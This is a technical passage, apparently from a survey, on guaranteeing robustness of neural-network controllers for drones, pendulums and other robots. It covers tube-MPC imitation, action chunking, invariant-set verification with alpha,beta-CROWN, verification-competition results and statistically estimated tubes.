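The one-number system x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w shows why the extra states are necessary. Holding this system at 0.5 takes a constant input of −0.1. A recording without disturbances contains only that state and that input, so a network that always outputs −0.1 matches it perfectly. Under this network, any deviation grows by a fifth at every step. The tube extends from 0.3 to 0.7, and the ancillary feedback u = v − 0.7(x − z) gives the right inputs at its edges, 0.04 and −0.24. Adding these two points to the training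 data teaches the network to correct deviations. The extra points take almost no computation because the feedback formula gives their inputs without solving a new MPC problem for each one.

Tagliabue and How enclose the tube in a box and use the centre of each face, which gives 16 extra samples per time step for a drone with eight state variables. They also tried all 256 corners. The results were about the same, but training took 114 seconds instead of 3.8.

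The method was compared with three common ways to train a copy. *Behaviour cloning* uses only recordings of the expert. *DAgger* lets the partly trained network fly and records what the expert would have done in the states it reaches. *Domain randomisation* adds random disturbances during training. In simulation, the drone flew a seven-second figure-eight against a wind force of 25% to 30% of its weight. The demonstrations contained no wind, except under domain randomisation.

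| Training method | Success rate in wind | Demonstrations needed to first reach 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0% | not reached |
| DAgger | 97.6% | not reached |
| DAgger, extra states from a region 5% as large as the tube | 83.3% | not reached |
| DAgger with domain randomisation | 99.1% | 20 |
| DAgger, extra states from the whole tube | 100% | 1 |

The policy trained with domain randomisation flew the path robustly after about ten demonstrations and 10.8 seconds of training. Tube sampling took about a third of that time. The third and last rows of the table differ mainly in where the extra states lie. Adding data close to the demonstrated path did not help, because the network needed examples as far from the path as the wind could push the aircraft.

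In tests on a real drone with wind, a hanging load and a drag plate, a network trained on one demonstration was about as accurate as networks trained on 10 or 20 with domain randomisation. An ordinary MPC broke its position limits when the drone carried the load in wind, but the tube controller and its copies did not. On the drone's own computer, the network took 0.03 milliseconds per action and the tube controller 8.4.

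During a 360-degree flip, the drone's dynamics are too nonlinear for a fixed gain, so the ancillary controller is itself an MPC. Solving it for every extra state would take too long, so Tagliabue and How linearise the MPC's response at each point of the recorded flight. The approximation error grows with the square of the distance from the recorded state. With DAgger and 18 extra states per time step, the network completed every simulated flip, with and without wind, after one demonstration and about 85 seconds of training. With domain randomisation, it completed 99% of flips in wind after 200 demonstrations and about 33 minutes of training.

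The flips after one demonstration were far from optimal, though. In still air, their cost exceeded the expert's by 747% on average, and nine further demonstrations reduced the excess to 29%. In these later rounds, the network trained only on the expert's exact actions, without the approximate samples.

### Ten flips by a 750-milligram robot

In *Aerobatic maneuvers in insect-scale flapping-wing aerial robots*, Hsiao, Tagliabue and colleagues (2025) used the same method on a robot four centimetres across that beats its four wings 330 times per second. The robot is unstable without control and so light that air currents and the tension of its power cable disturb its flight. Cameras track its position, and a separate computer runs the network and updates the commands 1,000 times per second.

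The robot made ten flips in an 11-second flight, with a root-mean-square position error of 2.49 centimetres, although the cable wrapped around its body twice. In another test, it darted back and forth between two points in a wind of 160 centimetres per second. The position error over five flights was 4.58 centimetres, 58.5% more than in still air. It was 4.72 centimetres when Hsiao and colleagues introduced errors of 33% into the conversion from commands to wing forces.

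These flights are good evidence that the controller works, but there is no proof for either the tube or the network. Hsiao and colleagues computed the tube by simulating the tube controller under sampled disturbances and drawing a box around the results. They write that the state stays in the tube for any disturbance sequence in W, but sampling can miss the worst sequences. In the one-number system with the weak feedback u = −0.3x, disturbances of at most 0.1 can take the state almost to 1. A constant disturbance of 0.1 takes it past 0.7 in 12 steps, but if the disturbances are independent and uniformly random, the state goes beyond 0.7 fewer than twice in a million steps.

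Hsiao and colleagues chose the network by testing the candidates from successive training rounds in a detailed simulation. They report no bound on the difference between the network and the tube controller, and no invariant set for the network. The tube is still useful in flight because it marks the states for which the network has training data. If the state stays outside the tube for too long, a simpler model-based controller takes over, stops the rotation and lands the robot. This limits the damage from a bad action but does not prevent the network from taking one. They demonstrated the takeover in a flight where the cable pulled the robot off course.

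### Why a small average error is not enough

Developers usually judge a copy by its average error on the expert's recordings. Suppose the expert is u = −0.7x in the one-number system and the recordings never leave x = 0. One network learns u = −0.7x + 0.001 and another learns u = −0.1x + 0.001. Both have an error of 0.001 on the recordings. With w = 0, the first never drifts by more than 0.002, while the second multiplies deviations by 1.1 at each step and drifts by about 138 in 100 steps. Comparing them with the expert across the whole tube, from −0.2 to 0.2, would reveal the difference, because the second network's error is 0.121 at one edge. For the same reason, Hertneck and colleagues tested their network on its own runs rather than the expert's.

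One might blame the instability of the system for this example. However, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that the same thing can happen when the system is stable both on its own and under the expert. By stable they mean that the effect of any perturbation dies out exponentially. They construct a family of such problems in which a learner can make its error on the expert's states as small as some ε, given enough recordings. But any method that returns a smooth, deterministic policy will, on at least one problem in the family, have an execution error of at least a constant times

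min(1.05ᴴ ε, c),

where H is the number of steps and c depends on how smooth the policy is. The factor 1.05ᴴ is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. Adding random noise to the actions doesn't help if the noise is the same in every state. The result covers every method that learns only from the recordings, including reinforcement learning on recorded data.

The proof relies on the learner not knowing the dynamics. Consider two possible systems, each with its own expert:

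x⁺ = 0.9x + u with the expert u = −0.5x
x⁺ = 0.9x − u with the expert u = 0.5x

Both systems are stable without control, and each expert improves its own system's factor to 0.4. If the experts swap systems, the factor becomes 1.4 and the state diverges. The system cannot be identified from recordings that stay at x = 0, but in this example a learner could avoid divergence by always outputting zero. Simchowitz and colleagues' proof uses two-dimensional systems in which outputting zero would not match the recorded actions. The learner therefore has to choose a policy without knowing which system it has, and may choose the one that destabilises the real system.

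Someone who knows the dynamics can avoid the problem by considering only policies that stabilise them. Simchowitz and colleagues show that if perturbations die out under the learned policy, the execution error is at most a constant times the average error on the expert's states, however long the run. The designer of a tube controller has a model, so the negative result does not apply to the networks described above. But it does apply, for example, to a network that learns from recordings of a human operator when nobody has a model of the system.

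The result is stronger for systems that are unstable without control. No method that learns only from the expert's normal runs can avoid exponential growth on every such problem, whatever kind of policy it returns. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that ordinary behaviour cloning works if the expert stabilises the system and its recordings are sufficiently spread out over the state space. Tube sampling spreads the data in a similar way, but the theorem concerns states the expert actually visits, so it does not cover tube sampling directly.

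### Playing several actions before looking again

Many robot-learning systems use *action chunking*, in which the policy predicts several actions from one observation and executes them all before taking another. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, argue that this can prevent errors from compounding, although control engineers would normally expect it to make a robot less robust because the robot cannot react during a chunk. Zhang and colleagues prove that long enough chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially if the system is stable without feedback.

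The pair of systems above shows how this can work. Suppose that the real system is x⁺ = 0.9x − u and the network has learned the wrong expert, u = −0.5x. If it observes the state at every step, deviations grow by 40% each time. With chunking, it observes x once and plays the actions that this expert would take in its own system, which are −0.5x, −0.2x, −0.08x and so on. These soon become small, and the system's own stability then brings the state back. Over a chunk of ℓ steps, the deviation is multiplied by

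2 × 0.9^ℓ − 0.4^ℓ,

which is 1.29 for four steps but 0.86 for eight. The wrong policy is therefore stable with chunks of eight, because it has fewer opportunities to do harm.

Simchowitz and colleagues observed a similar benefit in a simulation of one of their difficult stable systems. Behaviour cloning with an ordinary network accumulated large errors. A diffusion policy, which generates actions by a random process, had smaller errors, and using chunks of four or eight actions reduced them further. However, applying no control eventually gave smaller errors than any of the learned policies. In a system this stable, some of the benefit of chunking may come from interfering less.

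Chunking can do harm in an unstable system. For x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w with |w| ≤ 0.1, the correct feedback u = −0.7x keeps the state within 0.2 of the plan if it acts on a new observation at every step. The bound rises to 0.57 with chunks of four actions and to 1.66 with chunks of eight, because disturbances grow by 20% per step until the next observation. Chunking also makes errors in the policy matter more. If every correction is 25% too weak, the system is still stable with an observation at every step, because each deviation is multiplied by 0.675 per step. With chunks of eight, the same policy multiplies each deviation by 1.08 per chunk, so the state diverges.

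Whether chunking helps therefore depends on whether real robots are stable without feedback from the policy. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues argue that many are, because the policy often commands only positions, and a fast low-level controller moves the robot to them. The arm and this controller together form a stable system, which the policy then commands. The argument is convincing for an arm moving through free space, but weaker when the task involves something the low-level controller does not stabilise, such as a ball rolling on a tray.

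It also fails for robots like the flapping-wing robot, whose network commands forces and torques directly. When Hsiao and colleagues lowered the network's update rate from 1,000 to 50 per second, the position error rose by 472% and the success rate fell by 60%. All flights succeeded at 200 or more updates per second. Repeating an old command for 20 milliseconds differs from playing a planned sequence, but both delay the robot's response to a disturbance.

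For systems that are not stable on their own, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues recommend changing the data instead. They add random noise to the expert's actions in some of the demonstrations, so that the recordings show how the expert recovers. They prove that this keeps errors from growing exponentially if the expert stabilises the system. The noise leads to the kinds of states that a network's errors would cause, because both enter the system through the actions. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, enough noise worked about as well as more elaborate methods that repeatedly collect corrections from the expert.

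Noise injection and tube sampling both teach the network how to return to the path. Tube sampling can work from a single undisturbed flight, but it needs a model, a disturbance bound and an ancillary feedback. Noise injection needs no model, but someone has to disturb the real system while the expert controls it, which may be unsafe near a limit. Neither method bounds the error of the finished network, so an engineer who wants a guaranteed tube still has to find η separately.

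## 2018–2026: invariant sets computed for the trained policy itself

Most policies trained by reinforcement learning do not imitate a tube controller, so there is no tube to compare them with. The engineer can still look for an invariant set for the trained policy itself, which is a set of states that the system never leaves under that policy. The policy is a neural network too complicated to analyse by hand, so the proof depends on software that can bound the network's output at every state in a region.

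### The condition to prove

Let π be the trained policy and f the model, so that x⁺ = f(x, π(x), w). The engineer chooses a candidate Lyapunov function V and a level ρ, and tries to prove that the set V(x) ≤ ρ is robust positively invariant:

V(f(x, π(x), w)) ≤ ρ for every x with V(x) ≤ ρ and every w in W.

The two-unit network from the discussion of per-step certificates makes a small example. It outputs u = −1.7h₁ + h₂ − 0.3, with h₁ = max(0, x + 1) and h₂ = max(0, x + 2). Near x = 0 this equals −0.7x, the feedback used throughout. Below x = −1, h₁ switches off and the output becomes x + 1.7, so the correction gets weaker as the state moves further away. At x = −1.5 the network outputs 0.2, where the linear feedback would give 1.05. In the one-number system, the closed loop is

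x⁺ = 0.5x + w for x ≥ −1
x⁺ = 2.2x + 1.7 + w for −2 ≤ x < −1.

With V = x² and |w| ≤ 0.1, the interval [−r, r] is invariant for every r from 0.2 to about 1.33. If r is smaller, the disturbance can push the state out of the interval, and if r is larger, the weak correction lets the state escape on the left. Test runs that start near 0 would not reveal the upper limit.

The largest invariant set contains the states from which the system can safely start, while the smallest one bounds long-run drift, like the cross-section of a tube. Researchers who certify trained policies mostly maximise the set, so the sizes they report aren't bounds on drift. One can connect the two sets by proving that V falls at every state between their levels. In the example it does, so every path that starts within 1.33 of the target approaches the interval [−0.2, 0.2].

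### How a verifier covers every state

*α,β-CROWN* is a program that proves inequalities about neural networks. It builds on CROWN, a 2018 method for computing the kind of linear bounds that per-step certificates use. Given a box of inputs, meaning a lower and an upper limit for each variable, the program computes bounds on the network's output that hold everywhere in the box. If the bounds are too loose to show whether the inequality holds, it splits the box and recomputes the bounds on each part, a procedure called *branch and bound*.

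Interval arithmetic alone can prove that the example network keeps the state in [−1, 1], provided the interval is split into boxes. Over the whole interval, h₁ lies between 0 and 2 and h₂ between 1 and 3. The calculation treats them as independent of each other and of x, so it bounds the next state only by ±4. With eight boxes of width 0.25, the bounds are at most 0.9 for the inner six, which is good enough, but reach 1.025 for the outer two. Halving those two lowers their bounds to about 0.81, so ten boxes prove the claim. Ten pieces along each of six axes would make a million boxes, so it matters a great deal that tighter bounds need fewer pieces.

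Linear bounds prove the same claim without splitting, because both units are active throughout [−1, 1] and the closed loop is exactly 0.5x + w. On [−1.3, 1.3], h₁ can be active or inactive, so the verifier bounds it from below with a line α(x + 1), which is valid for any α between 0 and 1. The upper bound on the next state is 4.66 with α = 0 and 0.75 with α = 1. The program tunes such slopes by gradient ascent, hence the α in its name.

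The β refers to splitting on a unit instead of a variable. The method assumes that h₁ is active in one case and off in the other, and carries each assumption through the bounds. In the example, the closed loop is linear in each case. The next state lies between −0.6 and 0.75 when h₁ is active and between −1.26 and −0.4 when it is off, so two cases are enough.

The region V(x) ≤ ρ is rarely a box, so the verifier covers a box that contains it. At each point in the box, it only has to prove that either V(x) > ρ or the next state satisfies the condition. This "or" can be written as a requirement that the maximum of two quantities be positive. The network's ReLU units can compute that maximum, since max(a, b) = a + max(0, b − a). The policy, the dynamics, V and the logical condition thus become one large network with a single output, which the verifier has to prove is positive.

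### Training against counterexamples

If the proof fails, the engineer can change V, the policy or both. In the example, V = x² limits the set to 1.33 on both sides, although only the left side is a problem. An asymmetric V would allow the set [−1.3, 10] with the same policy. The engineer has to change the network's weights to extend the set further left.

Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, automate both changes. Their V is a quadratic function multiplied by a factor that a small network adjusts, by up to 50% in either direction in their main experiment. The training loop repeats the following steps:

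1. Draw random states and disturbances from a box, and penalise every violation of the condition.
2. Search for worse violations by *projected gradient descent*, which moves a point in the direction that makes the violation larger and puts it back in the box if it leaves. Add the results to the training data.
3. Penalise V for being too high at chosen states just outside the original certified set, so that the set grows to include them.
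4. Adjust the policy and V together to reduce the penalties.
5. When the search has found no violation for several rounds, simulate the system from a larger box and extend the region to cover the paths that converge.

The targeted search is necessary because random samples can miss violations that occupy a very thin area. Once the region stops growing, the weights stay fixed and formal verification begins. Junnarkar and colleagues look for the largest provable ρ by bisection, testing each candidate first with a quick search for counterexamples and then with α,β-CROWN.

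### A pendulum with certified performance

Junnarkar and colleagues certify two properties together. The set V ≤ ρ must be invariant, and the disturbances must have a limited effect on the output e, here the pendulum's angle and speed. The performance condition is

V(x⁺) − V(x) ≤ γ²d² − ‖e‖²,

where d is the disturbance and γ a chosen constant. Adding this up over a run shows that the sum of ‖e‖² is at most γ² times the sum of d², plus a term that depends on the starting state.

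The test system is a simulated pendulum that a motor has to balance upright. The motor is only just strong enough to hold the pendulum horizontal, and the disturbance is an extra torque of up to 10% of the motor's maximum. The controller has eight neurons and two memory variables, so the closed loop has four state variables. A second experiment removes the extra torque and lets the torque that reaches the pendulum vary arbitrarily within 25% of the commanded torque. The verifier treats this relative error as another input between −0.25 and 0.25.

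They compare their method with *linear matrix inequalities* (LMIs), an older technique that replaces each nonlinearity with quadratic bounds. The areas are in radians times radians per second.

| Method | Area, outside torque | Total time | Area, 25% input error | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMI, original controller and V | 0.16 | 2 s | 0.80 | 2 s |
| α,β-CROWN, original controller and V | 8.2 | 9 min | 6.0 | 21 min |
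| Training V only | 10.8 | 36 min | 7.1 | 106 min |
| Training the controller and V | 12.5 | 32 min | 8.1 | 115 min |

The final certified area in the first experiment is 78 times the LMI area. Most of this gain comes from the verifier, which certifies 51 times the LMI area before any training. Training the controller and V together enlarges the certified area by another 52%. With the trained V, a search found no counterexamples up to an area of 13.1, so the verifier's conservatism excludes at most about 5% of the possible area for this V and controller.

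The reported areas are projections onto angle and speed, so they include any pendulum state that is safe for at least one value of the controller's memory. A run that starts from such a state with a different value in memory may lie outside the certified set. The performance bound is loose. With γ = 100 and a constant torque at the limit of 0.075 newton metres, it allows a long-run root-mean-square error of 7.5, with angle in radians and speed in radians per second, so invariance is the more useful guarantee for a push that large.

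Parts of the calculation are not fully proved. To save time, Junnarkar and colleagues find the box around each set V ≤ ρ by sampling and then add a small margin. If a corner of the set extended beyond this box, the verifier would not check it. They also leave out a small region around the origin, because the two sides of the performance condition are equal there and the verifier can only prove strict inequalities. Finally, the proof is for a version of the pendulum that moves in steps of 0.01 seconds. None of these gaps looks hard to close for a system this small, and the method uses the pendulum's actual sine term instead of a Taylor expansion, which is an important advantage.

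### The Lyapunov benchmark in the verification competitions

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition compares such programs every year on the same problems and hardware of equal cost. One problem set, LSNC-ReLU, concerns the stability of a drone that moves in a vertical plane. The α,β-CROWN team proposed it and trained the network controller together with its Lyapunov function V. Each of the 80 problems covers a ring c₁ < V(x) < c₂, and the program has to prove the Lyapunov condition at every state in the ring or find a state that violates it. The average time limit is under half a minute.

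The task in cersyve, a related set of problems, is to prove that a learned safety certificate respects the constraints and defines an invariant set. The control tasks have two to six state variables. The table gives the number of problems solved, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). A dash means the results list no entry.

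| Program | LSNC-ReLU 2025 (of 80) | LSNC-ReLU 2026 (of 80) | cersyve 2025 (of 12) | cersyve 2026 (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 80 | 80 | 12 | 12 |
| Vibecheck | – | 80 | – | 12 |
| NeuralSAT | – | – | 10 | 12 |
| CORA | – | – | 11 | 11 |
| PyRAT | – | 8 | 8 | 11 |
| NNV | – | 9 | 3 | 5 |

On LSNC-ReLU, both α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved the condition in 68 rings and found counterexamples in the other 12. PyRAT solved eight problems and NNV nine, all among these 12, where finding one bad state is enough. Vibecheck was written in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent, so a new entrant can now catch up with the leading program quickly, at least on networks of this size. On cersyve, the number of programs that solved every problem rose from one to three within a year.

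LSNC-ReLU replaces the drone's real equations of motion with a small network trained to approximate them, so that the whole problem contains only one kind of nonlinearity. The combined network has 275 parameters. A proof shows only that the controller stabilises this approximation, and it extends to the drone only if someone bounds the approximation's error and adds it to W. The benchmark's description gives no such bound. All six inputs are state variables, so none of them can represent a disturbance. The competition is good evidence of how fast the programs have become, but not that the controller would stabilise a real drone.

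The programs can also give wrong answers. On the regular track in 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 problems and gave one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect, in a set of problems designed to hide counterexamples. NeuralSAT gave 94 such answers. Rounding is one difficulty. In 2025 the organisers found inputs that violated a condition on one computer but not on another. A proof with a clear margin is less sensitive to rounding than one that barely holds.

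### Policies trained only for reward

In the work described so far, training adjusted the policy, the certificate or both until a proof succeeded. But a regulator who receives a finished controller from a manufacturer cannot change it. To address this case, Song, Wang and Yang trained 45 policies with standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, fixed the weights, and only then looked for invariant sets (*Toward AI Trustworthiness*, 2026).

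A box is convenient for the verifier but rarely invariant. If a cart is at the right-hand edge of a box of positions and speeds and is still moving right, it will leave the box at the next step under any policy, because it cannot stop instantly. An invariant set has to exclude such corners, so it usually has a slanted or curved shape.

Song and colleagues let a network find the shape. They train an *invertible* network T, which maps every state to a point in another space of the same dimension and can be run backwards. In the new space, the candidate set is always the cube C in which every coordinate lies between −1 and 1. The closed loop f becomes

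g = T ∘ f ∘ T⁻¹,

which means going back to the original state, taking one step, and mapping the result into the new space. If α,β-CROWN proves that g maps the cube into itself, the set T⁻¹(C) is invariant for the real closed loop. The reason is short. If x lies in T⁻¹(C), then T(x) lies in the cube, so T(f(x)) = g(T(x)) does too, and f(x) is back in T⁻¹(C). In terms of the earlier condition, V(x) is the largest coordinate of T(x) in size, and ρ is 1.

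Training adjusts T and keeps the policy fixed. It penalises points in the cube that leave the cube within three steps, concentrating on the boundary, the worst points from earlier rounds and counterexamples found by a gradient search. Another penalty keeps the set centred where the engineer wants it.

The method found a proven set for every policy:

| System | State variables | Policies certified | Volume of the proven set | Volume the engineers preferred |
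|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 20 of 20 | 0.93 to 1.31 | 1.8 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 20 of 20 | 0.033 to 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Aircraft with vertical take-off, in a plane | 6 | 5 of 5 | 0.008 to 0.013 | 51.2 |

A policy trained only for reward can therefore be certified, in this case with up to six state variables. For comparison, Song and colleagues ran a method that Lujie Yang and others published in 2024, and it found no set for any of the policies. This is only weak evidence against the older method, which normally adjusts the controller along with the certificate and could not do so here.

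For the aircraft, the proven sets have only about 0.02% of the preferred volume. This is less severe than it sounds, because in six dimensions a box with sides a quarter of the preferred length would have about the same volume. The sets' shape is a bigger limitation. A typical set fills only 0.3% of the smallest box around it, which has a volume of about 4.2. An operator who knows that each state variable is within its range in the set still cannot conclude that the aircraft is safe, because the set includes only certain combinations of the six starting values.

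The most important omission is the disturbance, since the model is x⁺ = f(x). In the one-number system with gain 0.7 and w = 0, the interval [−0.01, 0.01] is invariant, but a single push of 0.1 takes the state far outside it. The training aims for states that return to a cube 0.5% smaller than C, and the final proof requires no margin. The proven sets might remain invariant under some disturbances, but the proofs don't establish this. One could add w to the verifier's inputs and require the cube to be invariant for every w in W. Such sets would probably be harder to find, and may not exist for some policies.

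The model is also the simulator in which the policies were trained. For a physical system, W would have to include the difference between the simulator and reality. Song and colleagues discuss one part of this difference, the motion between two time steps, and propose enlarging the set by a bound on it. They also suggest that this motion can be neglected in practice if the steps are short enough. That is reasonable for engineering, but the result is then no longer a proof.

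### Contraction: a certificate around every path

An invariant set around a target does not bound the distance from a moving plan. For that, one needs the property behind the nonlinear tubes: any two paths under the same inputs and disturbances approach each other. Such a system is *contracting*. The usual certificate is a *contraction metric*, a matrix M(x) that measures small deviations and may vary with the state. If A(x) is the closed loop's derivative at x, the condition is

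A(x)ᵀ M(x⁺) A(x) ≤ ρ² M(x) for every x in a region,

with ρ < 1. (The inequality means that the right-hand matrix minus the left-hand one has no negative eigenvalues.) Every small deviation then shrinks by at least the factor ρ at each step. With a bound w̄ on the disturbance in the same measure, the tube has a radius of at most w̄/(1 − ρ), provided that it and the shortest paths between its states stay inside the region.

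Contraction is a stronger requirement than invariance. In the example network, A equals 0.5 for x > −1 and 2.2 just below −1. With M = 1, the contraction condition holds only above −1, although the invariant interval extends to −1.33. If the network corrects deviations from a plan z through u = v + π(x) − π(z), the tube of half-width 0.2 is valid for every plan that stays above −0.8. If a plan goes below −0.8, the tube includes states where deviations grow.

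A network can represent M, and reinforcement learning can train it along with the policy. ContractionPPO (2026) attempts to learn a certificate this way. For any such method, the theorem proves that the tube exists if the inequality holds throughout the region. A training penalty checks the inequality only at sampled states, so the inequality may fail elsewhere unless the structure of the networks guarantees it. The tube also depends on an assumption about the dynamics and disturbances the robot will meet.

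Samples can easily miss a violation. For the example network, the inequality fails on only 0.5% of the interval [−1.01, 1], so 100 random states would all miss the violation about 61% of the time. A branch-and-bound verifier would find it, because the unit h₁ changes there. A learned metric therefore needs the same verification step as V before it can serve as a proof, and this step is harder because the condition contains derivatives of the network.

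### Tubes estimated from test runs

When a robot has too many state variables for a verifier, an engineer can estimate a tube statistically. The robot follows its plan in independent test runs, and the engineer records the largest drift in each. If r is the largest drift in 99 runs, the chance that the drift in a further run exceeds r is at most 1 in 100, because all 100 runs are equally likely to contain the largest drift. This bound requires no model and holds for any policy and any number of state variables.

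The 1% figure is an average over all the sets of test runs that could have occurred, so the chance of exceeding r may be higher than 1% for the set an engineer happened to get. To be 99% confident that this chance is at most 1%, the engineer needs 459 runs, the same number that Reist and colleagues used as their stopping rule. The policy also has to stay fixed. If an engineer tests 20 policies and keeps the one with the smallest tube, that policy needs new test runs, because the original ones are no longer a fair sample.

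Here sampled drifts replace the proof that the state stays in the tube. As with the reward certificates, the guarantee assumes that operating conditions follow the same distribution as the tests. For the weak feedback u = −0.3x, a tube estimated under random pushes would be narrower than the worst-case tube, and a steady push within the same size limit would take the state out of it.

The narrower tube is reasonable if the disturbances are random. For a warehouse robot that repeats similar tasks under similar conditions, it may describe the risk better than a worst case that never occurs. But it is a poor basis for safety if conditions can change or someone may choose the disturbances deliberately.

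### Lyapunov functions as rewards

Designers can also use a Lyapunov function to train a policy without certifying anything. A *control Lyapunov function* is one that some available input can always reduce. Designers build it from the robot's distance to a reference motion and reward the policy for reducing the function's value. This reward reflects at every step whether the robot is returning to the reference, so it gives the policy much more guidance than a reward for not falling over. CLF-RL applies the idea to humanoid robots and improves their tracking of the reference motion.

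The policy is now only rewarded for satisfying the inequality that would prove stability. Reinforcement learning maximises the total reward over the states visited, so a policy can let V rise at one step if this increases the total, and nothing constrains it at states that never occurred in training. Better tracking makes it more plausible that the closed loop has a useful invariant set, but it does not show where the set's boundary is.

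After training, an engineer could give a verifier the V from the reward as a first guess for a certificate. But verification is difficult for large systems. A humanoid with 60 state variables has ten times as many as the largest systems that Song and colleagues certified, and its speed also changes abruptly whenever a foot hits the ground.
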